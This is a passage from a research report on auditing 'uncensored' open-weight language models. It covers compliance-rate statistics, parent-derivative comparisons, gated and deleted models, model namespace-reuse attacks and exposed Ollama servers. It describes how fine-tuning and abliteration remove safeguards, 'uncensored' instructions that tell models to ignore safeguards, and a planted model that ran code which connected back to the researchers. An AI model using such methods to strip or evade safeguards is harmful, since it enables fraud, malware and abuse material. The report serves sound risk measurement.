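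A ρ of 0.3 is realistic, since an analysis of variance of the 20 compliance rates in the earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives about that value when GLM and Falcon are treated as separate families. Twenty models are too few to estimate ρ well, and the data are also compatible with zero. If ρ is 0.3, the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones, mainly because eleven of them come from Qwen.

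Researchers need the correction when they choose a few families and test many models from each, or when they want to predict how derivatives of future base models will behave. They do not need it when they draw a simple random sample from a complete list to estimate that list's average, because families already appear in such a sample in proportion to their size.

Linguists face the same problem, because related languages share features they inherited from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with a hierarchical model, which splits each language's value into a component shared by its family and a component of its own. In an audit, the equivalent would be:

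compliance rate = overall average + family component + individual component

Fitting this model shows how much of the variation lies between families and stops a large family from dominating the estimated overall average.

Picking one representative per family, as Sokhansanj's script was meant to do, avoids counting relatives as independent evidence, but the results can depend on which member is picked. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) warns that choosing a random language from each family can produce very inconsistent samples, because languages within a family also differ. In Sokhansanj's earlier results, Llama's representative could have had a rate of 35 or 84 percent. Family boundaries can also be unclear. Linguists struggle to classify creoles, which draw on several languages, and merges of models from different families are hard to classify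 for the same reason.

### Comparing each derivative with its parent

The 80.0 and 19.2 percent figures come from two groups of models, and most of the 20 modified models do not have their parent among the five controls. Part of the gap could therefore be due to differences between the original models. A matched comparison avoids this by testing each derivative and its parent on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge, and taking the difference.

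Judging by their names, four of the modified models descend from one of the controls. The rates again come from the earlier version.

| Modified model | Its rate | Original model's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct-abliterated-SFT | 96% | 12% | 84 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct-abliterated | 82% | 12% | 70 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-abliterated | 67% | 4% | 63 points |
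| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-Uncensored | 59% | 41% | 18 points |

The average difference is 59 points, close to the 55-point gap between the two groups, but individual differences vary widely. The DeepSeek derivative answers more than half of the prompts, but most of that compliance was already present in the original.

Matching also makes estimates more precise, because a prompt that both models answer, or both refuse, contributes nothing to the difference. Suppose a parent answers 10 of 50 prompts and its derivative answers 20. The derivative answers 12 that the parent refused and refuses 2 that the parent answered, so the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. If the two models had received separate sets of 50 prompts, the standard error would have been about 9 points.

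The comparison works only with the right parent, and declared parents are sometimes wrong. Even a careful study can choose a misleading reference. Han and Takahashi compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions, and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. But one of the eight, Llama-3.2-1B, is the reference model's parent, the version from before that training. It scored 17.5 points lower than the reference. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points, and the average loss on their separate measure of assistance with cyberattacks falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

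Another of the eight, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored within five points of the untrained version on all four of the study's measures. It may have come from that version too, in which case it never had the safety training that the comparison treats as lost. Comparing its weights with those of both possible parents could show which one it came from.

A matched comparison in English can miss a loss of safeguards in another language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT on harmless data in several languages. Fine-tuning in languages other than English generally made the model comply with fewer harmful English prompts. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original.

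Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all, which an automated judge may mistake for a loss of safeguards. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tests with one-word or one-letter answers. Some of these models answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. Using the same judge for parent and derivative does not solve this, because the judge mislabels only the derivative's responses.

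### How much scores vary by chance

Randomness in fine-tuning and in generating responses can make one derivative look safer or less safe than another. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which depend on a number called the seed. When generating a response, a model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token.

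Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how fine-tuning affected safety and the consistency of evaluation results in 150 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two collections of harmless questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. The other 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests.

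In the most extreme case, two models trained with different seeds fulfilled 73 and 82 percent of requests, a difference of about 40 out of 440. Both started from the same Llama weights and made four passes through the same Dolly data with the same settings. The models generated responses at temperature 0.7, so the difference combines randomness from training and from generation.

Changing the temperature had a less consistent effect. The Llama fine-tunes fulfilled more requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral fine-tunes showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across the five seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher with one fine-tune per setting could have reached the opposite conclusion. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated tests of a single model gave different scores, and that the scores usually varied more after fine-tuning.

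Despite this variation, fine-tuning on the original Dolly or Alpaca answers substantially increased compliance for both models and every seed. Training Llama on its own answers had a much smaller effect, which suggests that new content weakens the safeguards more than the process of fine-tuning does.

How much the seed matters depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether lantern-7b refuses harmful requests can ignore the seed, because the model's weights are already fixed. But if the auditor wants to know whether lantern-7b's training data weakens safeguards in general, lantern-7b is only one of the models that data could have produced. A nine-point difference between two hobbyists' models could come from their seeds alone.

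Randomness in a model's responses can change its test results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) varied across responses for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

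These changes partly cancel out in an average. Sokhansanj used a temperature of 0.7. If a model had an even chance of answering each of 10 of the 50 prompts and always responded the same way to the other 40, its compliance rate would typically vary by about 3 percentage points between runs. That could easily change the order of two models with similar scores, but it is far too small to explain the gap between 80.0 and 19.2 percent.

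An auditor who can run only a limited number of tests has to choose between testing more models and repeating tests. Suppose that the auditor can run 100 tests, that models' scores differ with a standard deviation of 16 points, and that repeated tests of one model vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing 100 randomly chosen models once each gives an average with a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for testing 20 models five times each. Repetition is more useful for comparing one derivative with its parent. Testing both models five times instead of once reduces the standard error in the difference between their scores due to random responses from about 4 points to 2.

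## Gated, renamed, deleted and offline models

An audit usually starts from the models a hub lists on a particular day. The auditor cannot access some of these models, and others have been renamed since an earlier audit. The list omits models that were removed from the hub or never uploaded to it.

### How coverage error works

Coverage error is the difference between the result for the models in the sampling frame and the result for all the models the auditor wants to describe. Let w be the fraction of models missing from the frame, c the share of listed models that are uncensored, and u the share of unlisted models that are uncensored. The true share is (1 − w)c + wu, so

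coverage error = c − [(1 − w)c + wu] = w(c − u)

Suppose that 10 percent of models are missing, and that 4 percent of the listed models and 14 percent of the missing ones are uncensored. The true share of uncensored models is then 5 percent, and an audit of the listed models underestimates it by one percentage point. Testing more of the listed models doesn't reduce this error, because the missing models are still left out.

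The auditor rarely knows u, the share of missing models that are uncensored, but it must lie between 0 and 100 percent. The true share of uncensored models in the example could therefore be anywhere from 3.6 to 13.6 percent. The measured share is too low if the missing models are uncensored more often than the rest, and too high if less often. A count of uncensored models is always too low if some of them are missing and the list has no other errors.

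### Gated models

Publishers on Hugging Face can gate a model by requiring users to accept conditions or share information before downloading it. Often a username and email address are enough, but some publishers approve each request by hand. The model's name, tags and download count usually remain visible. An auditor without access can still count the model and read its description, but cannot run it or compare its weights with other models' weights. Survey statisticians would call this nonresponse rather than coverage error, because the model is on the list. The same formula applies, with w as the fraction of models that the auditor could not test.

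In Longpre and colleagues' data, gated models received 3.6 percent of downloads in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4 percent, and those that also required users to provide information accounted for 1.2 percent. These figures come from a hand-labelled sample of the most downloaded models, so they don't show how common gating is among rarely downloaded ones.

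For popular models, leaving out everything gated would change a download-weighted result by at most 3.6 percentage points. The direction of the change depends on who uses gates. Meta gates its Llama models, and if most gated models are official releases with safety training, leaving them out makes uncensored models look slightly more common than they are. But makers of uncensored models can use gates too, and those who approve requests by hand can turn an auditor away.

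Gating causes more trouble for research on lineage, because a gated model can have thousands of derivatives. For *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) collected 196,211 language models and excluded 1,497 that required manual approval. That is less than 1 percent, but they named Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral as examples of base models that their program could not access. Without a base model's weights, an auditor cannot compare its compliance rate with those of its derivatives.

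*Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties can host copies of a gated model without requiring the login that the original publisher does. An auditor who cannot get the original can test such a copy, but has to consider whether someone altered it. The hub credits downloads of the copy to the account that uploaded it, so the 3.6 percent figure understates how often people download weights that their developer meant to gate.

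### Renamed models and reused names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner transfers the model to another account, the address changes, but the hub redirects requests from the old address to the new one. An auditor who combines lists from different dates by name, without following these redirects, will count the model twice.

The redirect from a transferred model's old address can stop working if the owner of the old account deletes that account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that anyone could then re-register the account name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that had followed the redirect would load the new model without warning. If the owner had deleted the model instead of transferring it, the old address would return an error until someone reused it.

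Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the attack on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. These findings are good evidence that the attack works, but not that it is common. Google has since introduced daily checks for models whose publishers have disappeared.

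The same weakness affects declared parents, because the base_model tag contains only a name. Suppose a company publishes a chat model, 300 people fine-tune it and declare it as the parent, and the company later deletes its account. If a stranger registers the old account name and uploads an uncensored model under the original model's name, all 300 tags will point to the wrong model. A classifier that uses links between models might then label many of the 300 fine-tunes as uncensored. Comparing upload dates would probably expose the mistake.

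Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a specific version of a model by its commit identifier, which refers to one saved state of the repository. Auditors can publish these identifiers with their results. If they publish only model names, someone who repeats the tests a year later may be testing different weights.

People also rename models after taking them off the hub. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, offered models called "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues learned from users' discussions on Discord that these were quantized copies of two Dolphin models from Hugging Face. An auditor of the hub would see both copies and their download counts, but nothing connecting them to Muah.AI.

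Lin and colleagues identified 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text generation, but could name the underlying models for only 65. They confirmed that 52 of these used open-weight uncensored models. They found the model's name by monitoring network traffic for over half of the 52, and from settings pages and user discussions for the rest. The 123 applications whose models they could not name may use uncensored models, ordinary models with special instructions, or a mixture, so 52 is a minimum. Tests that infer a model's parent from its outputs could reduce the number of unknown cases.

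### Deleted models and the copies they leave behind

After 10a Labs finished collecting data in March 2026, the account Triangle104 disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repackaged copies (11 percent of those in the census). *Uncensored Open-weight Models* does not say whether the owner or Hugging Face removed them. If nothing else had changed, a researcher repeating the census after the removal would have found 11,424 repositories instead of 12,360, and 2.1 copies per original instead of 2.4.

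10a Labs says Triangle104's models still exist as copies elsewhere, but it did not count how many do. The claim is plausible for most of them, since other accounts often copy the same originals, and the originals may still be online. Searching for another copy of each of the 936 models would test it. Anyone who downloaded the files before the removal can also keep using them or upload them again.

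Copies protect a model less well if they are likely to disappear together. If each repository independently had a 5 percent chance of disappearing in a given year, the chance of losing an original and two copies in the same year would be 1 in 8,000. But a single account can hold hundreds of copies, as Triangle104's did, so disappearances are not independent. Copies from three different accounts therefore protect a model much better than three copies from the same account.

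If the hobbyist who made lantern-7b deletes it, the stranger's quantized copy will remain. An auditor can still run the copy and may find the original's name on its page. But the full-precision weights and any record of how the hobbyist changed them are gone unless someone saved them. If several copies list the same missing parent, the auditor can still group them. Otherwise, the auditor may mistake them for separate uncensored models. Deletion can therefore lower the number of repositories in an audit while raising the apparent number of distinct models.

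### How deletion distorts trends

Longpre and colleagues' download history includes only models that were still public when the team collected the data. If a publisher deleted a popular model in 2024, the model's downloads are missing from the records for 2022 as well. Treating the remaining models as typical of all models would introduce survivorship bias.

Deletion can create an apparent trend if it affects some models more than others. Suppose that 1 percent of each year's uploads are uncensored, and that 20 percent of uncensored models and 10 percent of other models are deleted each year. Only 0.63 percent of the surviving uploads from four years ago would be uncensored, compared with 1 percent of new uploads. A researcher who sorted the surviving models by upload date would conclude that the uncensored share of uploads had risen by about 60 percent, although it had not changed.

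Uncensored models may well disappear more often than others, since Hugging Face moderators can delete models that users report. But survivorship bias is unlikely to explain the large increases researchers have found. The number of new uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' list rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Deletion alone could explain this rise only if about 95 percent of the April 2023 models had disappeared before the researchers looked, even assuming that all the March 2025 models survived. Nothing suggests losses that large. About 5 percent of the parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified were missing from the hub, although that figure covers models of all kinds and ages.

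Dated snapshots let researchers measure deletion. Since early July 2025, Lambert and Brand have run a program that records every public model's total downloads and other public metadata each day. Comparing two days' records would show which addresses had disappeared, though a researcher would have to check whether each model had been deleted, renamed or made private. The records contain no weights, so they can show that a model existed but not how it behaved.

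Saving the weights takes far more space. The most common repository size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was 15.8 gigabytes. If all 8,608 repositories were that size, a full archive would take about 136 terabytes. Keeping one copy of each altered model would reduce this considerably, but the auditor would need to know which repositories are copies.

Download counts can also be missing for models that are still online. Sokhansanj could not obtain them for 837 of the 8,608 repositories (9.7 percent), because the hub hides or does not track downloads for some models. The other 7,771 had 43.1 million downloads, which is therefore a minimum for the full set. At the same average of about 5,500 each, the 837 would add 4.6 million, though a single very popular model among them could add more. An auditor who treats a missing count as zero would wrongly conclude that nobody uses these models.

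### Copies on other hubs

Lin and colleagues searched five other model platforms for the 11,598 uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face. They found 3,826 of them, or 33 percent, on at least one of those platforms.

| Platform | Models also found there |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

The figures add up to 4,305, so some models were on more than one platform. OpenCSG and ModelScope account for 96 percent of the total. Lin and colleagues attribute the spread to smaller platforms copying models from Hugging Face to attract users, and the model cards on these platforms list Hugging Face as the source. The 33 percent therefore mostly reflects what platforms choose to copy and is weak evidence of demand for uncensored models in particular. A comparison with ordinary models would have shown whether uncensored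 ones spread more.

The researchers matched models by author and name, so they would have missed any renamed copy. They also searched in one direction, so a model published only on ModelScope could not be among the 3,826, and the researchers could not estimate how many uncensored models Hugging Face lacks. They therefore describe their total as a lower bound. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope or Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site.

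Sokhansanj considers other platforms a minor problem. He argues that far fewer people use them, that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, and that there is no evidence of different patterns there. The first point is probably right, but the 1,670 models on ModelScope show that regulation had not kept uncensored models off the platform. And because so few researchers have looked for different patterns, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

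Sokhansanj also checked OpenRouter and found one uncensored model among 529. He concludes that cloud services rarely offer such models. This is true of large services that publish a catalogue, but Lin and colleagues found 52 applications that show smaller services do offer them, sometimes under invented names.

### Ollama and local use

Ollama is a free program that downloads language models and runs them on the user's computer. It has its own registry of models, so someone can install an uncensored model with one command without visiting Hugging Face. 10a Labs examined 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of these, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their documentation, while 14 percent mentioned downloading models directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powered 30 percent of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly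 to its availability in Ollama's registry.

Hub downloads could therefore greatly understate the use of models that are popular on Ollama. The bias also affects comparisons. If two uncensored models have equal Hugging Face downloads but only one is in Ollama's registry, the listed model probably has more users. However, the 43 and 14 percent cannot be used to correct the download counts, because they measure mentions in documentation rather than installations.

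Some channels leave even less for an auditor to examine. People can share models as torrents, downloading pieces of the files from one another rather than a central site. They can also pass files on privately or keep them on their own disks. An auditor then has no central page to list, and no operator counts all the downloads.

### Scanning the internet for local models

Researchers can observe a small part of local use by scanning the internet for exposed Ollama servers. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, through port 11434. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet may be able to reach it. A scanner contacts many internet addresses and records which ones respond like an Ollama server.

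*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, and *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) both tracked exposed servers for most of a year or longer. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a smaller count. The blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares two searches of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

| Source | Period | Ollama servers found |
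|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days, February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 |
| Censys | Undated | 10,600 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |

The two largest figures are cumulative totals. Xu and colleagues recorded about 4.8 million address-day pairs, or an average of roughly 13,300 reachable addresses a day. They saw 26.4 percent of the addresses on only one day. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of the servers in its dataset just once, while the 13 percent it saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 percent of observations.

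A cumulative total can count one computer several times, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses. This repeat counting could inflate the total considerably, since SentinelLABS found 56 percent of its servers on networks in a category that includes home internet providers. Scans can also miss servers. Xu and colleagues checked only port 11434, but Censys, which scans every port, found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports. If the same share applied to Xu and colleagues' data, the average day would have had about 17,700 reachable addresses instead of 13,300.

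The Shodan figures show how much a count can depend on the search tool. Shodan's September figure of 1,139 servers is less than a tenth of the average that Xu and colleagues observed during a year that included that month. Shodan was probably missing most exposed servers, so better indexing could account for most of the 22-fold rise in its count over seven months. The blog post's author accepts that indexing improved but doubts that it explains the whole rise.

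These scans are better evidence of which models people run than of how many people run them. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families however it weighted the data. Of the quantized versions it saw, 72 percent used 4-bit formats and 19 percent used 16-bit formats. An auditor who tests only full-precision weights is therefore not testing what most of these servers run.

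The scans provide little information about safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, 0.1 percent of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards, but it could see only the instructions that servers revealed. The count also gives almost no indication of how many servers have uncensored models, which don't need such instructions because their makers have already changed the weights.

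Exposed servers are also not a random sample of local use, because they belong to people who changed the default setting, some on purpose and some perhaps without realising that strangers could connect. No scan will find a copy of lantern-7b running on a laptop with the default settings.

### Estimating how many models every list misses

The method based on marked animals, described earlier, is called capture–recapture. Suppose that one list has 8,000 uncensored models, another has 12,000, and 6,000 models are on both. The second list includes 6,000 of the 8,000 models on the first, or 75 percent. If it also includes 75 percent of all other uncensored models, its 12,000 models are 75 percent of the total:

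estimated total = 8,000 × 12,000 / 6,000 = 16,000

The two lists contain 14,000 different models between them, so the estimate implies that 2,000 are missing from both.

The estimate is too low when both lists are made from the same keywords. Suppose there are 24,000 uncensored models, of which 16,000 are advertised as uncensored and 8,000, like lantern-7b, are not. One search finds half of the advertised models and the other independently finds three quarters. The lists then contain 8,000 and 12,000 models, with 6,000 in common, so the estimate is again 16,000. This is correct for the advertised models but omits the other 8,000, a third of the total, and a researcher could not detect the error from the lists alone.

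The estimate gets worse if some advertised models are easier to find than others. Suppose half of the 16,000 use the word "uncensored", which both searches include, and the other half use rarer terms.

| Group | Models | On the first list | On the second list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncensored" | 8,000 | 6,400 (80%) | 7,600 (95%) | 6,080 |
| Rarer terms | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 4,400 (55%) | 880 |
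| No terms | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 6,960 |

The lists are as long as before, but the larger overlap lowers the estimate to about 13,800, which is now too low even for the advertised models. A high overlap can therefore mean either that two searches found nearly everything or that they covered the same places.

Renaming has the opposite effect. If 300 of the 6,000 shared models changed their names between the two searches and the researcher matched the lists by name, the overlap would appear to be 5,700, and the estimate would rise from 16,000 to about 16,800. Turnover can have a similar effect, because a model deleted before the second search or uploaded after the first cannot be on both lists. These errors might cancel out the effect of shared keywords, but an auditor has no reason to assume they will.

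A random sample of the whole hub makes a much better second list, because it gives lantern-7b the same chance of selection as a model with "uncensored" in its name. An auditor might draw 10,000 of the hub's 3.2 million repositories, test every one to which the test applies, and find 60 uncensored models, of which 36 are also on the keyword list of 12,000. The list would then cover about 60 percent of the hub's uncensored models, which implies a total of 20,000. Because the estimate rests on only 60 models, the 95 percent range would be wide, from roughly 17,000 to 25,000. This check is possible but slow, since installing the sample would take one machine about ten weeks.

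Even this sample includes only models that are public on the hub at the time. A model that its maker never published cannot be on either list. With the same lists of 8,000 and 12,000 models and an overlap of 6,000, the formula gives 16,000 whether ten uncensored models are unpublished or a million.

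## From audit results to claims about risk across the ecosystem

Even a complete list of uncensored models would not show how much harm they cause. People who discuss audit results often conflate six claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The table applies these claims to lantern-7b.

| Claim | What it means for lantern-7b | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Such models exist | It answers requests that its parent refuses | Tests of the model and its parent |
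| They are common | Many other derivatives do the same | A random sample of the hub |
| People download them | It and its copy have 4,060 downloads | Download records without automated traffic |
| People use them | Someone runs it and reads the answers | Usage records, surveys or applications built on it |
| They help someone do harm | A user writes a more convincing scam with it | Records of real cases, or experiments |
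| The harm would not have happened otherwise | The same user would have failed with other tools | A comparison with people who had only those tools |

Together, the claims connect audit results to risk across the ecosystem. Hub audits mainly provide evidence for the first three. Weak evidence about how many such models exist or how often they are downloaded does not defeat the argument, because extra harm requires only one such model and one person who uses it. Both figures do affect how much harm to expect.

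### Existence, number and downloads

Uncensored models clearly exist. In an earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 19 of 20 modified models complied with harmful requests more often than any unmodified control did. This premise concerns only whether the models refuse, so it holds even if their answers are useless.

There is much better evidence that uncensored models are easy to find than that they make up a large share of the hub. Sokhansanj found 8,608 uncensored model repositories, about 0.4 percent of the more than 2 million repositories on the hub at the time. That share is small, but a person who wants an uncensored model needs only one. The count may also be too low, because keyword searches miss models with neutral names.

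Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the thousands of uncensored repositories with available figures. That is roughly comparable to the 38.4 million that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, had by itself at the time.

The ratio cannot support a more precise conclusion, because the hub's rule for GGUF files inflates the uncensored total and automated tests probably inflate the figure for Qwen. The ratio also holds only for September 2025. By May 2026, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand, and the uncensored total will have grown too.

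Estimates of total downloads of uncensored models also depend on who compiles the list. In Lin and colleagues' list, Mistral-7B-v0.1 has more than 19 million downloads, about 11 percent of the total, which implies a total of roughly 175 million. That is four times Sokhansanj's figure, although Lin and colleagues stopped collecting data two months earlier. Part of the difference is that Lin and colleagues include official releases that never had safeguards.

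Neither total measures how many people downloaded the models or why. The people behind the 43.1 million downloads could be mostly novelists or mostly criminals.

### Applications and forum posts as evidence of use

Applications built on uncensored models are better evidence of use than downloads, because a downloaded model may never be run. Two teams searched for such applications, and one also searched underground forums.

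| Where researchers looked | Candidates | Kept | How they classified them | Classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (10a Labs) | 44,705 repositories | 1,643 | Automatically, with no human check reported | 411 (25%) |
| GitHub (Lin and colleagues) | 1,045 repositories | 229 | Two security professionals read them over seven days | 14 (6%) |
| Websites (Lin and colleagues) | 853 sites | 52 | GPT-4o and manual review, then identification of the model | 43 (83%) |
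| Three underground forums (Lin and colleagues) | 16,106 listings | 32 | Keyword filters, then manual review | Not reported |

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched GitHub for model names, application terms and topic tags. It kept every application that used, defaulted to or merely recommended an uncensored model. It classed an application as malicious if its purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous", meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The largest groups were general chatbots (37 percent), cybersecurity tools (16 percent) and document-processing tools (16 percent).

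The two GitHub studies disagree about how many applications are malicious largely because they define "malicious" differently. All 14 applications that Lin and colleagues counted as malicious offer sexual role-play or storytelling, and they describe most of the others as benign. 10a Labs also looked for hacking tools, and found 257 cybersecurity applications and nine malware generators. At Lin and colleagues' rate of 6 percent, about 100 of 10a Labs' 1,643 applications would be malicious, instead of 411. Security tools are also hard to classify from their descriptions, since a hacking tool may be meant for testers whom companies pay to attack their systems.

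The same problem affects the websites. Only 10 of the 52 offer help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues count another 33 as malicious because they offer sexual role-play or storytelling, much of which may be legal fiction for adults. The search also favoured such sites, because two of the seven directories the researchers used specialise in sexual chatbots, and the researchers included every site listed in those two.

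Some of the websites clearly have customers. Of the 52 sites, 71 percent charge by credit or subscription, and the holders of 183 accounts on Muah.AI's discussion server said they had paid for membership. But 71 percent also offer at least one closed or safety-trained model, so a visitor may never use the uncensored one.

Lin and colleagues searched the forums for 1,124 keywords taken from the names of uncensored models. The 32 listings mentioned 61 models in total. Twenty advertised applications, and twelve shared instructions for building one. The listings are direct evidence of interest among people who visit criminal forums, but sellers can lie about which model a product uses, and a listing does not show how many people bought the product. The search would also miss sellers who hide the model's name or trade in private chats.

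New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, around the time Ollama was maturing as an easy way to install models and months before Heretic made uncensored models much easier to produce. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications follows ease of installation more than the number of uploads.

The timing is good evidence that the later surge in uploads did not start the rise. It is weaker evidence that Ollama played a role, because AI coding assistants, which make any application easier to write, were also improving. Comparing this trend with the trend in new applications for ordinary local models would help separate these explanations.

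The GitHub applications show that people use uncensored models, but not how many people do so or what share of them intend harm. The applications have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of seven each, and 37 percent of the stars belong to 109 applications that use models from huihui-ai. Most of the applications could therefore be toys, but public applications may be a poor guide to criminal use because people who plan serious crimes have little reason to publish their code.

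### From use to help with harm

An application designed for harm may never have harmed anyone. To support the next premise, researchers need cases in which a model contributed to actual harm, or experiments in which it made a harmful task easier.

The clearest cases involve images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Producing this material is itself the harm, so researchers don't need to show that somebody later acted on it.

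The censuses of uncensored models focus mainly on text. Sokhansanj excluded image generators, partly because people routinely modify and run them locally, which makes them harder to track. But the best evidence of harm concerns image generators, so citing the abuse images together with the 43.1 million downloads combines two different groups of models.

For text models, the link to harm is usually less direct. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers produced basic malware with an uncensored model, then refined it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards, so the result depended on both models. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but it isn't evidence that criminals use it.

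High compliance rates do not fill this gap, because a model may answer 95 percent of harmful requests with information that is wrong, too vague or available on the first page of a web search. The harmfulness ratings GPT-4o gave in Lin and colleagues' tests are more informative than refusal counts, but GPT-4o rated the answers without testing the instructions in them.

Few documented cases of harm from text models name a particular derivative, but this is only weak evidence that text models cause little harm, because such cases are hard to document. A person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with the model's developer or the hub. An investigator who finds a scam email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. The lack of records is also not evidence that harm has occurred.

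### When harm is rare and severe

Averages can hide most of the risk if serious harm is rare. The expected harm from a group of models is:

expected harm = users × share who attempt an attack × chance that the model makes the difference × harm per successful attack

"Makes the difference" means that the attack succeeds with the model and would have failed without it. The table compares 5,000 weak derivatives with one capable derivative over a year. All the numbers are invented.

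| | 5,000 weak derivatives together | One capable derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Users who attempt a serious attack (1 in 10,000) | 500 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the model makes the difference | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected extra successful attacks | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Expected harm at $100 million per attack | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

The capable derivative has 0.04 percent of the users but accounts for two thirds of the expected harm. An ordinary audit would probably miss it. A random sample of 100 models has a 2 percent chance of including it, and 100 draws weighted by number of users have about a 4 percent chance. If all 5,001 models answered 95 percent of harmful requests, even an auditor who tested it could not tell from its compliance rate that it was more dangerous.

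The result depends heavily on numbers that refusal tests do not measure. If the weak models made the difference in 1 of 10,000 attempts instead of 1 in 100,000, their expected harm would be $5 million, five times that of the capable model. The example therefore shows only that low download counts do not rule out obscure, capable models as the main danger on the real hub.

A record without disasters would not rule it out either. In the original example, the expected harm is $1.5 million a year, but there is about a 93 percent chance that five years would pass without an extra attack.

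Real derivatives can start from very capable models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

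Most uncensored models are much smaller than these leading releases. In the 10a Labs census, 41 percent of entries had 3 to 8 billion weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes considerable computing power and expertise.

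But the same framework describes how the risk could spread. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and people with fewer resources can then use it. They may not need their own hardware. Venice.ai already sells access to an uncensored version of GLM 4.7 Flash, though that model is older and less capable than GLM-5.2.

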